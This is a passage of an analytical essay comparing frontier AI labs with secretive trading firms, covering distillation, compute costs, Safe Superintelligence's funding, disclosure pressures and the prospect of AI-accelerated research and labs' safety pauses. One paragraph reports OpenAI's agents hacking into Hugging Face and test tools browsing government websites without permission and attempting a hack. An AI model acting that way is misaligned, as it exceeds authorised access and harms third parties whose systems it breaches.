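At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost the rival $50,000. The rival still needs a good model of its own to start from and the computing power to train it, and distillation doesn't reveal how the first lab trained its model. But the rival is in a better position than Bessemer with his microscope, because it can train its model directly on the answers.

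A lab can ban distillation in its contracts, limit how much each customer can ask, and hide the reasoning that leads to an answer. Rivals can get around the usage limits by spreading their questions across many accounts.

If the lab kept the model for its own use, nobody outside could send it questions. Rivals would still see some of its output in software the lab sold or papers it published, but they couldn't choose what the model worked on and would have far fewer examples to learn from.

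This would probably slow the open-weight developers, although nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on distillation. It would slow the other leading labs much less. Google and OpenAI matched each other's models within 14 days. Training and testing a large model takes longer than that, so they can hardly have been copying and must already have been working on similar improvements. Big Technology counts as many as seven labs that may now be near the top, which makes independent discovery even more likely. The lab's lead ends when the first competitor catches up, so it gains little by holding back the slower ones.

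Departing staff would also remain a danger, whatever safeguards the lab copied from trading firms.

A model is also easier to steal than a factory process. Walter Liew still needed DuPont's retired engineers after he had its drawings, but someone with a copy of a model's parameters and enough suitable computers could run it almost at once. Keeping the model private doesn't remove that risk. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Most of them may have been minor, but a lab seems to have a lot to protect.

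### Paying for a private lead

Medallion eventually paid for itself and handed back both the outsiders' capital and most of its profits.

OpenAI is in the opposite position. In the second quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Its costs were therefore about $19 billion, or $2.84 for every dollar of revenue. Those costs included staff pay in shares, which uses no cash, but the quarter's loss still exceeded the $10 billion that Medallion keeps invested.

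The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on computing by 2030. Medallion's trading gains from 1988 to 2018, about $100 billion on Zuckerman's figures, would cover less than an eighth of that. At an even pace over five years, OpenAI would spend $100 billion every seven months.

The comparison somewhat overstates what a lab that kept its model private would need, because much of that computing would serve customers, and such a lab would have no customers. If half the computing were for customers, the lab would still need $428 billion for the rest, more than four times what Medallion made in 31 years. OpenAI could also scale back its plans, but if its rivals didn't do the same, it would risk losing the lead that was supposed to pay for the computing.

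No lab has that much money of its own, so it has to show investors that its models are valuable. Selling access gives investors good evidence, because customers test the model every day and keep paying for it. Investors can see the sales without learning how the lab trained the model. TSMC's customers provide similar evidence when they test its chips.

A lab that used its model only for trading would face a worse version of the hazelnut trader's problem, because a convincing trading record takes years to build and the lab's lead may last only months. The lab could instead show its research to a few investors, but most of them couldn't judge it.

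### What Safe Superintelligence raised

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's lab, has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. It raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, and even investors had seen little of the research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, noted that SSI had no revenue.

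SSI guarded its work much as trading firms do. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, still left for Meta that summer.

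The largest investment came from Nvidia, which announced in July that it had put money into SSI after "obtaining rare access" to its work, and that its new computers would give SSI about ten times as much computing power (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia invested about $5 billion, which brought the total to $8 billion, according to The Economist's figures cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a total of more than $7 billion and notes that SSI had not yet released any notable models or papers.

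Nvidia is well placed to make such a deal. Its engineers can judge AI research better than most investors, and since it sells chips to every lab, it would lose a lot of trust by sharing one customer's secrets. Nvidia also gets some of its money back when SSI buys its computers. Alphabet, which supplies SSI with its own AI chips, had invested in SSI alongside Nvidia in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

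So a lab can raise money for secret research if its founder is famous enough and its suppliers want it to grow. But $8 billion would have covered OpenAI's costs for only about 38 days at the second-quarter rate. Singh reports that 29 labs founded over two years, including SSI, raised $23 billion in total, and that fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. The $23 billion would have covered OpenAI's costs for less than four months.

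Sutskever says he is pursuing a different approach from OpenAI's, so SSI may not need to spend as much. But because SSI keeps its research secret, outsiders can't tell whether the approach works. Most of its investors seem to have bet on Sutskever's record, which includes some of the best-known results in modern AI. Few other founders could raise money this way.

Their patience may also be running out. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for signs of a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first model within days. Nobody had confirmed a launch by the end of November.

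### What outsiders can see

Renaissance has never announced a new trading signal, whereas Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Although only selected partners could use the model, every rival knew that it existed and roughly what it could do.

Anthropic still had reasons to announce the model. It was preparing to sell shares, and a secret model does little to attract investors or recruits.

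By mid-June a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had the top score in yaroslavvb's comparison. If it was at least as good as Mythos Preview, the partners' head start over other customers lasted about two months. Global News reported on 30 November that Anthropic had since paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them. A lab trying to profit from using its models itself would have paused the release but gone ahead with the internal deployment.

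A model's actions can also expose it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gulf News, OpenAI later admitted that tools it was testing had browsed US government websites without permission and tried to hack one. A faulty trading model, however much money it loses, can't break into another company's computers. After such a break-in, a lab has to explain to the victims, the police and the press what it was running.

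Trading funds deal with auditors, tax authorities and market regulators, who mostly examine trades after they are made and rarely need to know how good the forecasting model is. An outside evaluator of an AI lab wants to know how good the lab's models are. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. Within weeks METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, which competitors would have wanted to know.

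OpenAI has released sensitive figures of its own accord. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November, the company explains that it decided to publish the history of its models' perplexity "despite its competitive sensitivity". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

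1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. A competitor that tested its own models on the same text could use OpenAI's chart to work out how far ahead or behind it was, though not how OpenAI had made the improvement. A firm that wants to hide its lead therefore can't publish such a chart.

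Governments also care about AI models in a way they have never cared about trading signals. The US Senate took an interest in Medallion's returns mainly because of the tax on them. OpenAI writes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI systems, which they see as vital to their security. Their interest could help a lab keep its secrets, as Taiwan's National Security Act helps TSMC. But a government that considers a model vital to its security will want to know what the model can do, and may want to use it or decide who else can.

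A lab would also find it hard to hide the money it made from a secret lead. Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts, and shareholders would notice $30 billion a year that didn't come from customers. A lab that stayed private could avoid publishing accounts, but its suppliers and lenders would still see much of what it spent and earned.

### A lead that grows

Everything so far assumes that a lab's lead shrinks over time. That may stop being true if the lab can use its best model to build the next one faster. By contrast, a trading signal earns money for more research but doesn't make the next signal much easier to find.

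The effect also depends on how fast rivals work. If AI help doubles the speed of the lab's research, the lab does 24 months of unaided work in a year.

| Rival's research speed | Rival's work in a year | Extra lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 (slightly worse AI) | 21.6 months | about 6 weeks |
| 2 (equally good AI) | 24 months | none |

The last column shows the time the rival would need, at its own speed, to make up the difference. The lab could turn a four-month lead into a sixteen-month lead if the rival had no AI of its own, but it would gain only about six weeks if the rival had a model nearly as good.

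Keeping the model private could therefore give a lab a large advantage over rivals with no comparable model, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have their own.

The best evidence that the effect is real is METR's finding, reported by Global News, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the speed in the table, but the finding compares Anthropic's progress with what the company would have achieved without AI, not with progress at OpenAI or Google. Amodei wrote in the same month that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to "in the near future".

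Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also expects progress to speed up sharply within a year or two as AI takes over more of AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was speaking for himself, and his forecast is about AI in general. Faster progress everywhere would lengthen one lab's lead only if that lab automated its research well before the others.

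There is little sign of that so far. The gap between closed and open-weight models grew only from three months to four between Epoch's two reports, and the leading labs overtook each other within weeks in early 2026. Most of that evidence is older than METR's finding, so it can't rule out a recent change. But Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, even though the company was already using AI heavily in its own research.

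Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Research goes about 2.2 times as fast when *f* is 60 per cent and *k* is 10. Even if AI did that 60 per cent instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. The lead can keep growing quickly only if each new model takes over more of the remaining work, or if the lab can buy enough computers to shorten the waiting. A lab that has given up its sales would have to find the money for those computers somewhere else.

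The labs have also chosen to slow down. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. OpenAI writes that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Both companies cited safety, and both must think faster self-improvement is a serious possibility, since they would otherwise have had less reason to slow down.

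A two-week wait is as long as the leading lab's entire lead in two of the four cases in the first table. Amodei had recommended a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.
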